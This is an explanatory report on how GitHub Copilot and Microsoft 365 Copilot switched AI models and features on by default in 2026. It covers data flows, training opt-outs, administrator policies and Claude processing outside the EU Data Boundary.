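# Default-on AI features and an organization's control over where its code and data go

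## How AI features reach an organization's data, and why default settings matter

Default-on AI features are software functions that use AI and run unless someone turns them off. They include assistants that summarize documents, draft email or suggest code. They also include less visible changes to a product an organization already uses, such as a new AI model behind an existing button or a new use for data the vendor already collects. The vendor chooses each default setting, and an organization that never checks the setting keeps that default. Its code, email and documents can then go to new places without anyone there deciding that they should.

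GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train AI models on individual subscribers' exchanges with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. To judge a change like this, an administrator (the person who sets software policy for an organization) has to know what data the assistant transfers.

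### The path of a prompt

Suppose a developer using Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, asks Copilot to explain the function that processes user logins. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat Explained* (2025) traces the path of such a question. The Copilot extension, an add-on that runs on the developer's machine, searches a local index of the project for files and functions that look relevant. It selects snippets of code, since size limits usually rule out sending all of a large codebase, and combines them with the question and metadata such as the extension's version. It encrypts this package and sends it to a proxy, an intermediary server in the cloud, which applies security checks and filters and forwards the request to a large language model. The model processes the prompt and produces an answer, a step called inference, and the answer returns through the proxy.

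When a developer types a one-sentence prompt to an AI assistant, some of the company's source code can leave the machine with it. Code completion doesn't need a written prompt. While someone types in the editor, the extension can repeatedly send small requests in the background to fetch suggestions.

How long a vendor keeps an organization's data depends on how people use the AI feature. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, by the Microsoft employee jorgebalderas (2025), lists the retention periods for GitHub's two business plans. GitHub keeps no prompts or suggestions from chat and completion in the editor, but it keeps them for 28 days when people use Copilot in other ways. In both cases, it keeps data about user engagement for two years. GitHub keeps session logs from Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks by itself, for the life of the account.

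Microsoft often already holds a work document before an employee asks its AI about it. An organization that subscribes to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office programs and cloud services, has a tenant, meaning its own account and data within a service that many customers share. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize a Word document, the request includes the prompt, the document's contents and the computer's network address. Microsoft says diagnostic data may go with it, recording whether Copilot returned a response, how long that took, and whether the employee kept the summary. Copilot can also add material from the tenant's emails, chats and files before the prompt reaches the model, but Microsoft says it adds only material the employee has permission to open.

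Copilot then stores the prompt and the response, with its citations, as a history. Administrators can search that history and decide how long to keep it. Microsoft's August 2026 guidance keeps this arrangement, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. Microsoft does not use prompts, responses or the tenant's data to train the underlying models.

Web search is another path for data. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* gives an example involving Copilot Chat, a version of the assistant that cannot search the organization's files by itself. A user writes that the company is considering acquiring a firm named Fabrikam and asks for a summary of Fabrikam's finances. Copilot Chat sends two short queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The queries don't mention the acquisition or include the user's or tenant's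 name, but they fall under different terms from the prompt. Microsoft is a processor for the prompt, which in EU data protection law means a party that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. It is a controller for the Bing queries, meaning the party that decides why and how to use the data.

### Separate flows, separate switches

One question to an assistant can therefore set off several flows of data, and each has its own control.

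| Flow | What moves | Where the control is |
|---|---|---|
| Context and inference | The prompt, with code snippets or a document's text | The setting that turns the AI feature on or off |
| Web search | A few words derived from the prompt | An administrator's setting, and a toggle for the user |
| Storage | Prompts and responses | Retention policies in Microsoft 365; GitHub's published periods for Copilot |
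| Telemetry | Data about use, performance and errors | The telemetry level in VS Code; the diagnostic data level in Microsoft 365 |
| Training | Interaction data: prompts, outputs, code snippets and their context | The vendor's terms on business plans; a personal privacy setting on GitHub's individual plans |

Closing one route to an organization's data leaves the others open. A subscriber who opts out of training still sends code to the model with every question. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest" from training and says it chose that phrase deliberately, because Copilot does process private code while someone is using it.

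Turning off telemetry can take more than one setting. VS Code's telemetry setting has four levels, from "all" to "off", and an administrator can fix the level for every machine. However, Microsoft's *Manage telemetry in enterprise environments* warns that the setting does not control every data transfer across an organization. Some extensions from other companies do not follow it. It also has no effect on Copilot's export through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data. An organization can use this export to monitor its own AI agents, and the exported data can include the full text of prompts. Administrators control the export separately, and since July 2026 they have been able to fix its destination and decide whether it captures prompts (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI*, 2026). In the office programs, administrators can refuse "optional"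 diagnostic data (Microsoft, 2025), but the only way to stop the data a feature needs to work is to turn the feature off.

### Who holds the switch

The vendor decides which on/off settings exist and what their defaults are. Microsoft offers no such setting for some functions, including the service that checks whether an office program has a valid license.

Where a switch does exist, the administrator can usually overrule the user. In VS Code, an administrator's policy overrides both the vendor's default and the developer's choice, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*. But a policy can also be left "Not Configured", in which case it enforces nothing and VS Code follows the developer's setting or, if there is none, the vendor's default. When neither the administrator nor the developer has chosen a setting, a change to the vendor's default takes effect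 without any action by the customer.

Policy failures can also be easy to miss. If a policy value contains a syntax error, VS Code does not apply it, and the only sign is a log entry. Microsoft provides a diagnostic command that lists which policies are and are not in force on a given machine.

Employees who sign in with personal accounts bring their own settings. The employer's contract with GitHub, including its terms on model training, doesn't cover a developer who uses a free Copilot plan on a work laptop. VS Code has a policy that disables all AI features until the user signs in to a GitHub account that belongs to an approved organization.

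### Four designs

Vendors have four main ways to build the choice into a product. A default-on feature with opt-out runs unless someone refuses, while an opt-in feature runs only if someone agrees. These two designs can use the same switch and differ only in what happens when the administrator does nothing.

In a plugin-based design, the AI code is a separate component that is not on the machine until someone installs it. An administrator can check for it as for any other program, and a change to the default settings has no effect on machines without it.

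A kill switch is a single setting that turns off all AI features in a product. The one in Mozilla's Firefox browser also blocks future AI features, so administrators do not have to make a new decision at every update. A vendor can provide a kill switch and still ship the features turned on by default.

### Local and cloud enforcement

An organization can use its own firewall to enforce its decision about a desktop program. Copilot's extension has to cross the company's network to reach GitHub, which publishes the addresses the extension uses. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of the list, has one address for the extension's telemetry, another for experiments and several for code suggestions, so a firewall can distinguish some of the flows. Each type of subscription also has its own address, and GitHub explains how to allow the business plans and block the personal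 ones. jorgebalderas called firewall rules the most reliable way to block the free plan, since some code editors have no setting for it.

A firewall that checks only addresses cannot distinguish a harmless question from one that contains a trade secret, because the contents are encrypted. To distinguish them, the company needs its own inspecting proxy, which Microsoft describes as an optional step in the prompt's path. An office firewall also doesn't help with a laptop whose traffic bypasses the company's network.

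A firewall gives an organization much less control over Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the email is already on Microsoft's servers. Copilot retrieves a message, adds it to a prompt and sends the prompt to a model, all within Microsoft's cloud, so none of this traffic crosses the customer's network. The firewall can cut an employee's connection to the service, but it cannot block a transfer between two of Microsoft's machines. To stop the processing, the administrator has to use a setting that Microsoft provides and trust that Microsoft's software applies it.

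It is harder for a company to check what happens to its data in the cloud. A company can record the traffic that leaves its own network, and Microsoft supplies a viewer for the diagnostic data its Office programs collect. But for processing inside the cloud, the customer relies mostly on the vendor's own logs.

### Evidence that defaults stick

Research on other kinds of choices suggests that default settings matter a good deal, though they would hardly matter if administrators reviewed every setting. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, all from studies that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. Participants were more likely to end up with an option when it was preselected, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets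 with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect and two went in the opposite direction. Effects were larger in consumer choices and where people could see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The effort of switching away made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that the experiments hardly varied it. Real institutions do vary that effort, as Chile did when it replaced a checkbox for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement.

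*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. It also describes an older organ-donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, and 42% agreed when it was not. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed. In that experiment, the opt-out result was close to what people chose when asked, while the opt-in result understated how many people would agree when asked.

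None of these results is about IT administrators. The meta-analysis sorted its studies into consumer, environmental and health choices. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* comes somewhat closer, with two field studies in Switzerland that covered some 8,000 enterprises as well as over 200,000 households. When suppliers made renewable electricity the standard option for existing customers, about 80% of both the enterprises and the households kept it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years. But an electricity tariff is one decision with a price attached, while an administrator faces hundreds of settings and has a professional duty to review them. The number of settings should make administrators more likely to keep the defaults, the duty to review them should make them less likely to, and the size of the effect on administrators remains a guess.

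### The arguments for and against

Vendors argue that people cannot use a feature they have never come across. The organ-donation result gives this some support, since a feature that is off by default may stay off in organizations that would have wanted it. Vendors also argue that usage data improves quality. GitHub reported that training on interaction data from Microsoft's employees had raised the acceptance rate of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, though it gave no figures. It expects data from a wider range of users to help further. Microsoft uses telemetry from VS Code to decide who receives new features early and to see how people use them, and users who turn telemetry off may get those features later. Default-on can also save administrators work. When Microsoft brought models from the AI company Anthropic under its own customer terms, it argued that the change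 "simplifies the experience".

Customers object mainly to vendors deciding for them whether AI features are switched on. In April 2026 a customer of Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, started a forum thread titled *Stop switching AI features on without us asking (Copilot Ticket Summaries)* (2026). The customer's company had already tried the AI summaries and decided not to buy them, but Zendesk was about to switch them on for everyone. Another participant wanted to opt out, but the form was on a cloud storage site that their employer's web filter blocked, so they had to forward the link to a personal email address to fill it in. One short thread cannot show how common such problems are, but it does show that an opt-out can be hard to use for the organizations that restrict their data most tightly.

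Advocates differ on how much to ask for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out of training. The Zendesk customer with the blocked form went further, wanting no AI feature to start without an administrator's action. The argument for this stronger demand is that an organization that misses a useful feature loses some time but can turn it on later, whereas changing a setting does not bring back confidential code or email that has already gone somewhere it should not have.

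## GitHub Copilot: training on user data and automatic activation of new features

In 2026 GitHub announced four changes to Copilot's defaults. The first lets GitHub train AI models by default on data from users of the individual plans, Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+. The other three mainly affect the organizational plans, Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, and turn on models and features for which no administrator has chosen a setting.

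### Training on individual subscribers' data

GitHub announced the training change on March 25, a month before it took effect on April 24. Until then, GitHub had said it didn't train on data from any plan, according to *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+*, a post on the developer blog of Classmethod, a Japanese IT company. Under the new terms, subscribers who don't opt out give GitHub and its affiliates, which include Microsoft, a license to train models on what they send to Copilot and what it returns.

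The data includes much more than the questions people type. GitHub lists:

- suggestions that the developer accepted or changed
- prompts, including the code snippets that the model saw
- the code around the developer's cursor
- comments and documentation that the developer writes
- file names, the structure of the repository (the project's store of code) and the way the developer moves around in it
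- the use of features such as chat and inline suggestions
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Even without any code, folder and file names can reveal an unannounced product or a client. GitHub says it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data, and removes identities or aggregates the data "when possible". It also says it doesn't give the data to outside model suppliers for their own training.

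People who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out. Anyone else who wants to opt out has to use the setting under "Privacy", which stops the collection only from then on. GitHub says it may add more products to the program.

GitHub excludes interaction data from Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and "enterprise-owned repositories" from training. Its exclusion of private repositories covers only code "at rest", meaning in storage. The revised terms of service treat private code as input once a user gives it to an AI feature. If a developer on a Pro plan opens a file from a private repository and Copilot sends the 40 lines around the cursor to the model, GitHub may train on those lines unless the developer has opted out, but it is not allowed to take the rest of the file from the repository.

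### Personal plans on company code

A company's code can end up in this program even if the company never signed up for an individual plan. An employee with a personal Pro subscription can use Copilot on the employer's project, and a contractor can use it on a client's. Permission to train depends on a setting in the developer's account, which the code's owner does not control. The developer may have no right to license the code, but finding the developer in breach of contract would not remove it from a training set.

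GitHub's exclusion of enterprise-owned repositories closes part of this gap. An enterprise on GitHub is an account that can hold several organizations. Because the exclusion depends on who owns the repository, it should apply even when the developer uses a personal plan. It does not clearly protect a small firm whose repositories belong to an ordinary organization account, or a company that hosts its code elsewhere.

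An employer can also close part of the gap by buying the developer a seat. When an organization adds someone to Copilot Business or Enterprise, GitHub cancels their individual plan, and the organization's contract and policies then apply. This doesn't cover contractors, staff outside the software team, or anyone at a company that decided not to buy Copilot. A company without Copilot can therefore be more exposed to training on its data than one that pays for it.

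Most Copilot policies apply only to users who get their license from the organization, so they do little to restrict people with outside licenses. However, an enterprise can block Copilot cloud agent, which carries out coding tasks on GitHub's servers, for everyone who works in its repositories. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), organization owners and repository administrators also gained control on October 8 over whether people with outside licenses can ask Copilot to review code. Neither control affects what a developer does in an editor with a copy of the code on a laptop.

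Washington State University responded with its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which approves Copilot for university-owned or sponsored code only through licenses that the university manages. Staff and students may not use a personal plan on that code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. The approval gives the university a record of who may use a personal plan, but the training setting is in a private account, so the university has to trust users to keep it off. An employer that wants firmer control can block personal plans at its firewall or through VS Code's sign-in policy, but only on networks and machines it manages.

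### What an unconfigured setting used to mean

On the business plans, administrators control Copilot through policies, most of which turn a single feature or model on or off. Many administrators never set some of these policies. Under the older rules, GitHub described "Unconfigured" as a placeholder and treated the policy as disabled until someone selected an option. An administrator could therefore keep a new feature off by leaving its policy unset.

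GitHub upheld that rule as recently as November 2025, when it fixed a fault that had sometimes let organizations enable a policy their enterprise had left unconfigured. GitHub (2025) said policies would now "remain restricted unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". It left on the policies that organizations had already enabled through the fault, to avoid disrupting their work.

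Agent mode, in which Copilot carries out multi-step tasks inside a code editor, was running for all users before administrators had any policy to control it. When GitHub added the policy, it chose Enabled as the setting, again to prevent disruption. In both cases GitHub left on what was already running, which is easy to defend when developers depend on a tool. The 2026 changes are harder to defend on that ground because they switch on models and features that the organization was not using.

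### New models from August 26

GitHub reversed its default for AI models first. Administrators had been turning on each new model by hand. In July, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* that generally available models (those past the preview stage) would be on by default. Administrators could opt out with a single setting and had 28 days to do so before the change took effect.

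The change also covered existing models that GitHub counted as unconfigured. At the enterprise level, these were models that no administrator had added to the enterprise's model list. At the organization level, they were models that the enterprise had made optional and the organization's owner had neither enabled nor disabled.

Enforcement began on August 26 and reached different customers at different times up to September 1. Since then, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*, each model in the settings has had one of four states:

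- **Enabled:** an administrator has explicitly turned the model on.
- **Disabled:** an administrator has explicitly turned it off.
- **Delegate to enterprise teams/apps or organizations:** the model takes its setting from a team or organization within the enterprise.
- **Delegate to default policy:** the model follows the global default, which is on unless an administrator changes it.

The last state replaces "unconfigured". When an administrator changes the global default, every model in this state changes too, while models with an explicit setting stay as they are.

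Some models stay off regardless of the default. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* lists models still in preview, open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3, whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to run, and models that GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Some enterprises have restricted Copilot to models that process data in a chosen region or that meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. Models that don't meet an enterprise's restriction also stay off for that enterprise.

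GitHub therefore still asks for an administrator's approval before it offers a model that requires data retention, but not before it offers one from a supplier the organization has never used. The change had already turned on Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for organizations that kept the default, according to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), an article on a technology news site. No code goes to an enabled model until a request uses it, but a developer can choose the model without the administrator knowing it is available. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, from the consultancy Convective, advises organizations whose rules limit which suppliers may see their code to set their list of models before the next one is released.

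### One merged Copilot, with longer storage

Two days after the model change began, GitHub (2026) announced that "no earlier than" September 28 it would merge three products with separate policies: Copilot Chat on github.com, Copilot Chat in the GitHub Mobile app, and Copilot cloud agent. One policy would control the merged product, which would be on by default.

The merged product uses the cloud agent's system, so GitHub will also keep chats from the website and the mobile app for the life of the account instead of 28 days. Developers paste all sorts of things into chats, including error logs with customer details, and a company that allowed chat because GitHub deleted it after 28 days would have based that decision on a limit that will no longer apply. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, an article for a German AI news site, argues that the change belongs in a company's data-deletion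 plan, which sets out when it erases personal data. Cornelißen also notes that GitHub announced the change under a harmless-sounding heading about policies and billing.

Customers can refuse, and GitHub let administrators do so before the launch, under an entry marked "coming soon". But those who refuse lose Copilot on github.com and in GitHub Mobile. Under separate policies, an administrator could allow chat, with its 28-day storage, and block the agent. Under the merged policy, a company that wants chat on the website must also accept the agent and the longer storage. GitHub calls leaving the setting unchanged "Stay opted in", but the product is opt-out because it starts without anyone's agreement.

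The same notice changed a default that affects cost more than data. Copilot code review, in which Copilot reads a proposed code change and comments on it, has several levels of effort. From September 28, the "Default" setting would mean Balanced instead of Lite, which Cornelißen expects to cost customers money without their noticing. An organization that had explicitly selected Lite would keep it, but one that had left the setting on "Default" would switch to Balanced, even though its settings page would still show "Default".

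### Features from October 22

On September 24 GitHub extended the model rule to Copilot's features, again with 28 days' notice. The new policy, called "Default policy for new features", has three settings, as Digital Matters describes them:

- **Enabled:** users get current and future eligible features by default.
- **Disabled:** current eligible features stay off, and an administrator has to approve future ones.
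- **Let organizations decide:** the owners of each organization in the enterprise choose for themselves.

GitHub sets the policy to Enabled by default. It told administrators: "If you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22." As with models, GitHub keeps any setting that an administrator has chosen explicitly. Before that date, a banner in the settings showed how many eligible policies were still unconfigured.

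The policy covers generally available features and supported client programs on one settings page, including Copilot's command-line tool. It also covers two policies on other pages, one for Copilot code review and one for MCP servers, which connect an AI assistant to outside tools and data. Both can affect where data goes. Switching on the MCP policy lets developers connect Copilot to sources such as a customer database or a company's internal documents, but doesn't create any connections itself. Convective calls the MCP policy the setting with the most reach and the one it would never leave to a default.

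GitHub offers its own MCP server, which lets an assistant reach an organization's material on GitHub. Disabling the MCP policy doesn't stop other companies' programs, such as Cursor or Claude, from using that server. GitHub directs administrators to separate instructions for those programs.

The new default does not apply to preview features, which remain opt-in. If an administrator has already made a choice about a preview feature, that choice carries over when the feature becomes generally available. GitHub also excludes the two policies that restrict Copilot to models in a chosen region or to FedRAMP models, which makes sense because switching them on could remove models that people are using. The last exclusion is a setting that stores sessions from the command-line tool and VS Code in the cloud.

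The switch may not have reached every customer on the announced date. GitHub's documentation still described the feature policy as not active when Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026), an article on an Indian business news site, appeared on October 22. The article called that day the start of a gradual change and advised administrators to check their accounts. An administrator who missed the date may therefore still have had time to choose, but one who checked on October 23 and found nothing new could have wrongly concluded that the change did not affect them.

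### A worked example

Suppose a company has one GitHub organization. Its administrator disabled model A in the spring, has never made a choice about model B, and has never opened the page for MCP servers. Model B is generally available, and none of GitHub's exclusions applies to it. The organization now has one default for models and another for features. The table shows what developers can use if the administrator sets both defaults the same way.

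| Item | Old rule | Both defaults "Enabled" | Both defaults "Disabled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, explicitly disabled | Off | Off | Off |
| Model B, never configured | Off | On | Off |
| MCP servers, never configured | Off | On once the feature policy takes effect | Off |
| An eligible model released next month | Off | On at release | Off until an administrator enables it |

If the administrator does nothing, the "Enabled" column applies. Three of the four rows give a different result from the old rule, even though the company's settings stayed the same.

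The feature default and the model default are easy to confuse. An administrator who reads about the October change and sets the feature default to Disabled will keep MCP servers off, but Model B will stay on because it follows the model default, which took effect in August. To get every result in the "Disabled" column, the administrator has to change both defaults.

Disabling a model explicitly also keeps it off if the default later changes. If an administrator sets the model default to Disabled and a successor changes it back to Enabled, model B turns on, along with every other model that follows the default. Model A stays off because someone disabled it explicitly. An organization that has reviewed and rejected a model is therefore safer disabling it explicitly than relying on the default.

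In an enterprise with several organizations, the features a developer can use may depend on where their license comes from. Suppose the enterprise lets organizations decide, and a developer has licenses from two of them, one that has disabled MCP servers and one that has enabled them. According to GitHub, the least restrictive policy usually applies in such conflicts, so the developer could probably use MCP servers. When the licenses come from two different enterprises, the most restrictive policy almost always applies. Developers who get their license directly from the enterprise aren't covered by "Let organizations decide", and a separate setting determines what they can use.

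Delegating the decision also requires more people to make it. Convective warns that if the enterprise chooses "Let organizations decide" and an organization's owner does nothing, that organization's unconfigured settings follow the default, and the teams with the least oversight get the change without noticing it. GitHub advises enterprises to review who can edit policies and to watch the audit log for changes. That advice helps when a colleague edits a setting, but in the 2026 changes GitHub altered what the existing settings meant.

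### The price of refusing

Setting the defaults to Disabled nearly restores the old rule, and Convective recommends it for companies without a process for reviewing new AI features. They can still turn features on one at a time. The drawback is the continuing work, which became visible in November when GitHub scheduled ten models for removal from Copilot.

GitHub removed three of the models on November 16 and plans to remove six more on December 14 and one on December 18. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, a report on an IT news site, GitHub automatically enables the suggested replacements where the model default is on. If the default is off, someone has to enable each replacement manually, or developers lose a model they rely on without getting a replacement. KBY Technologies calls this a "quiet trap" because the organizations that turned the default off are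 probably those that reviewed their AI tools most carefully.

That is a drawback, but a limited one. If an administrator forgets to enable a replacement, developers will probably tell them the same day, and they can fix it with one setting. But they may never find out about a model that came on automatically if they overlook it at first, because nothing has stopped working.

If an organization keeps the default on and blocks only unwanted models, blocking one model does not block later models from the same supplier. For example, GitHub is due to remove Gemini 3.8 Flash, among other models, on December 14 and suggests Gemini 4 Hydrogen instead. A company that disabled the older model because of how its supplier handles data would have to disable the new one separately, and do the same for each later release from that supplier.

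The list of models that developers see may also be incomplete. GitHub removed Claude Opus 5 from the menu in November but kept it as a fallback for refusals. KBY Technologies takes this to mean that Copilot can still pass a request to Opus 5 when the chosen model declines to answer. GitHub says existing enterprise policies still apply to Opus 5, so an explicit setting matters even after a model has left the menu.

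### GitHub's reasons

GitHub argues that with the default on, users get the latest models "without the need for administrator intervention". The argument is somewhat persuasive when models are added and retired as quickly as they were that autumn. On November 17, for example, Microsoft's MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash became available in Copilot, so an organization that approves every model by hand would have had two more to consider while still dealing with the retirements. Separate approvals may add little for a company that already trusts GitHub's choice of suppliers.

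But that is an argument for offering automatic activation, which GitHub could have done by letting administrators opt in. Instead, the company has to assume that administrators who left the settings unchanged would have agreed. Under the old rule, some had left them unchanged to keep features off, and GitHub can't tell from the settings which administrators did so and which never looked.

When the model policy took effect in August, GitHub said it was "evaluating" whether to require an explicit decision on the global setting and remove the "Delegate to default policy" state. Every policy would then reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". A month later, GitHub announced the feature policy, which again infers a choice when an administrator hasn't made one. GitHub gave no date for requiring an explicit decision and did not explain what it would do if an administrator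 never made one.

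## Microsoft 365 Copilot: new model suppliers and processing outside Europe

Microsoft's 2026 changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot are harder to notice than GitHub's new defaults, which added models to a menu where developers could see their names. In Copilot, an employee can enter a request in the same box as before while a different company in a different country processes it. Microsoft brought in two outside suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to run models outside Microsoft's own infrastructure. It also allowed some European customers' prompts to go to data centers in North America and Australia. Most of these changes took effect for customers whose administrators had made no choice.

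Microsoft previously described Copilot as running on Azure OpenAI, a service that hosts OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own cloud, and said that prompts and responses stayed within Microsoft 365. OpenAI made the models but received no customer data because Microsoft ran them. Microsoft's February 2025 list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle customer data on its behalf, included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic (Microsoft, 2025).

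### Where Microsoft promises to process data

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA): Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Eligible customers have it in their contracts at no extra charge. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna (2026) says the commitment goes beyond what regulations require.

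The commitment has exceptions. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* describes two: staff outside Europe can remotely access data stored inside the boundary, and Microsoft transfers some data out to keep its services running. Microsoft's *Optional service capabilities that transfer Customer Data or pseudonymized personal data* lists further exceptions for features that send data out of the boundary if an administrator allows them and employees use them. When such a feature is on by default, the exception applies to every customer that hasn't turned it off.

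Microsoft also promises some customers that Copilot will process their data in their own country. According to Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026), a post on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft 365, in-country processing became available in the UK, Australia, India and Japan by the end of 2025. Microsoft advertised it as "your data, your control", but a footnote limited the promise to models hosted on Azure OpenAI, which excludes models that Anthropic or OpenAI run themselves.

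### Anthropic's move from opt-in to default-on

Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot in September 2025 as an opt-in, and administrators who wanted them had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, a post on Office 365 IT Pros, a blog for administrators, quotes Microsoft's warning from that time that its Product Terms and data processing agreement "do not apply". Microsoft's commitments on data location, auditing and copyright claims did not apply either. Microsoft calls a supplier on these terms an "independent processor".

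On December 8, 2025, Microsoft added a switch for Anthropic's Claude models to the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where administrators manage a tenant. On January 7, 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, so Microsoft's contract now covered its models. Microsoft turned them on by default for most commercial customers. It left them off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and did not offer them in its government clouds.

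European customers who had opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again. Office 365 IT Pros found this reasonable because those customers had agreed to a different arrangement. But the same reasoning was not applied to customers elsewhere. A US company that had considered Claude in the autumn and decided against it still had Claude turned on in January, unless its administrator found the new switch and turned it off.

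The new contract did not change where data was processed. Data leaves Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centers, mainly in the United States, according to *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026), a report for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft.

Employees can sometimes see when Copilot is using Claude. Copilot displays an indicator, and in some places they have to select Claude. Other features use Claude without offering a choice, including Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and the Office programs, and the AI functions in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Researcher, an agent that compiles reports, uses Claude and OpenAI's models together by default.

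### A separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint

For four months, Claude was off by default for European tenants. On April 3, 2026, Microsoft announced a separate setting for Claude in the office programs. cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) reproduces the notice. The setting would be on from May 4 for existing tenants in the EU, EFTA and the UK unless an administrator changed it, and it was on from the start for tenants created after March 25. Excel and PowerPoint came first, and Word was due in the summer.

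Microsoft disclosed that this processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary, but said it would store no customer data there and would encrypt all data in transit. In January, Microsoft had kept Claude off in Europe because of processing abroad, but by May it no longer considered that a sufficient reason, at least for these programs.

The apps setting was also independent of the global Anthropic setting. Nothing changed for tenants that already had Claude on globally. Under the notice, the apps setting was "otherwise" on by default, even for tenants whose administrators had explicitly turned Anthropic off. One of these administrators complained on Microsoft's forum that disabling Anthropic globally would not help, and found it "really strange" to have to accept terms in order to refuse the processing (Emiliabergstrom, 2026, *Can't turn off antropic for agentmode*). This is one person's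 account of a settings page that Microsoft had changed the same week, but the notice supports the main complaint.

Microsoft's notices appear to contradict each other on whether Claude would be on by default in Word for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK. On April 30, Microsoft (2026) announced that users could choose Claude when editing Word documents with Copilot, starting in mid-May, but that in those regions it would be off until an administrator enabled it. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had told the same customers that Claude would be on by default in the office programs, including Word once support arrived.

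Each notice most likely concerns a different setting. The instructions in the April 30 notice lead to the global Anthropic setting, which was off by default in Europe. The April 3 notice concerns the apps setting, which was on. If so, a European tenant that had changed neither setting got Claude in Excel and PowerPoint on May 4, did not get it in Word that month, and would get it there when Microsoft added Word to the apps setting. An administrator who read only the April 30 notice could reasonably have concluded that Claude would stay off in Word until someone turned it on, but that would have become wrong over the summer.

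### Claude on by default in Europe from December 9

Lamanna announced on November 5 that Microsoft would bring Claude's processing inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026, so that European customers would no longer have to choose between Claude and Microsoft's regional commitments. Lamanna also wrote that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could enable it. By November 14, Microsoft planned to change that default by turning Claude on for all users on December 9 in tenants that had made no selection, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026).

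Microsoft says it will respect an explicit refusal, but it is retiring the option to allow Claude in the office programs only. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), tenants that use this option will move to "All users", the broadest remaining one, on December 9 unless someone picks another setting first. An administrator who deliberately limited Claude to Excel and PowerPoint will then also find it in Copilot Chat, Researcher and Copilot Studio (a tool for building agents). GitHub's new defaults, by contrast, left explicit choices alone.

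If an administrator turned Anthropic off globally in January but never noticed the apps setting that came on in May, Microsoft could treat the tenant as having refused Claude or as allowing it in the office programs. The administrator can remove the uncertainty by selecting "No users" before December 9.

Processing starts to move into the boundary in early December, and Lamanna's deadline for the move is the end of the year. If a tenant's processing has not moved by December 9, when the default changes, its prompts to Claude could still leave Europe for a few weeks.

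UK customers get the new default but not the new processing location. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Register, reports that Microsoft will turn Claude on for UK tenants that have made no choice, while Anthropic processes the data in the United States. The UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and Microsoft's promise of processing within the UK doesn't cover Claude. In January Microsoft had treated the UK like the EU, and the processing has not moved closer to the UK since then.

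Microsoft still requires an opt-in for Claude models with data retention, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stores data from these models itself, mostly for up to 30 days, and Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover that data. GitHub made a similar exception. The 2026 decisions suggest that Microsoft asks for consent when a model falls outside its contract, but no longer consistently does so when the only issue is that processing takes place abroad.

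### Flex routing

A tenant that avoids Claude and uses only the models Microsoft runs can still have its prompts processed outside Europe, because of a setting called flex routing. It lets Microsoft send the work to the United States, Canada or Australia when many people use Copilot at once and European data centers run short of the specialized chips needed for inference. Microsoft says these periods are usually brief.

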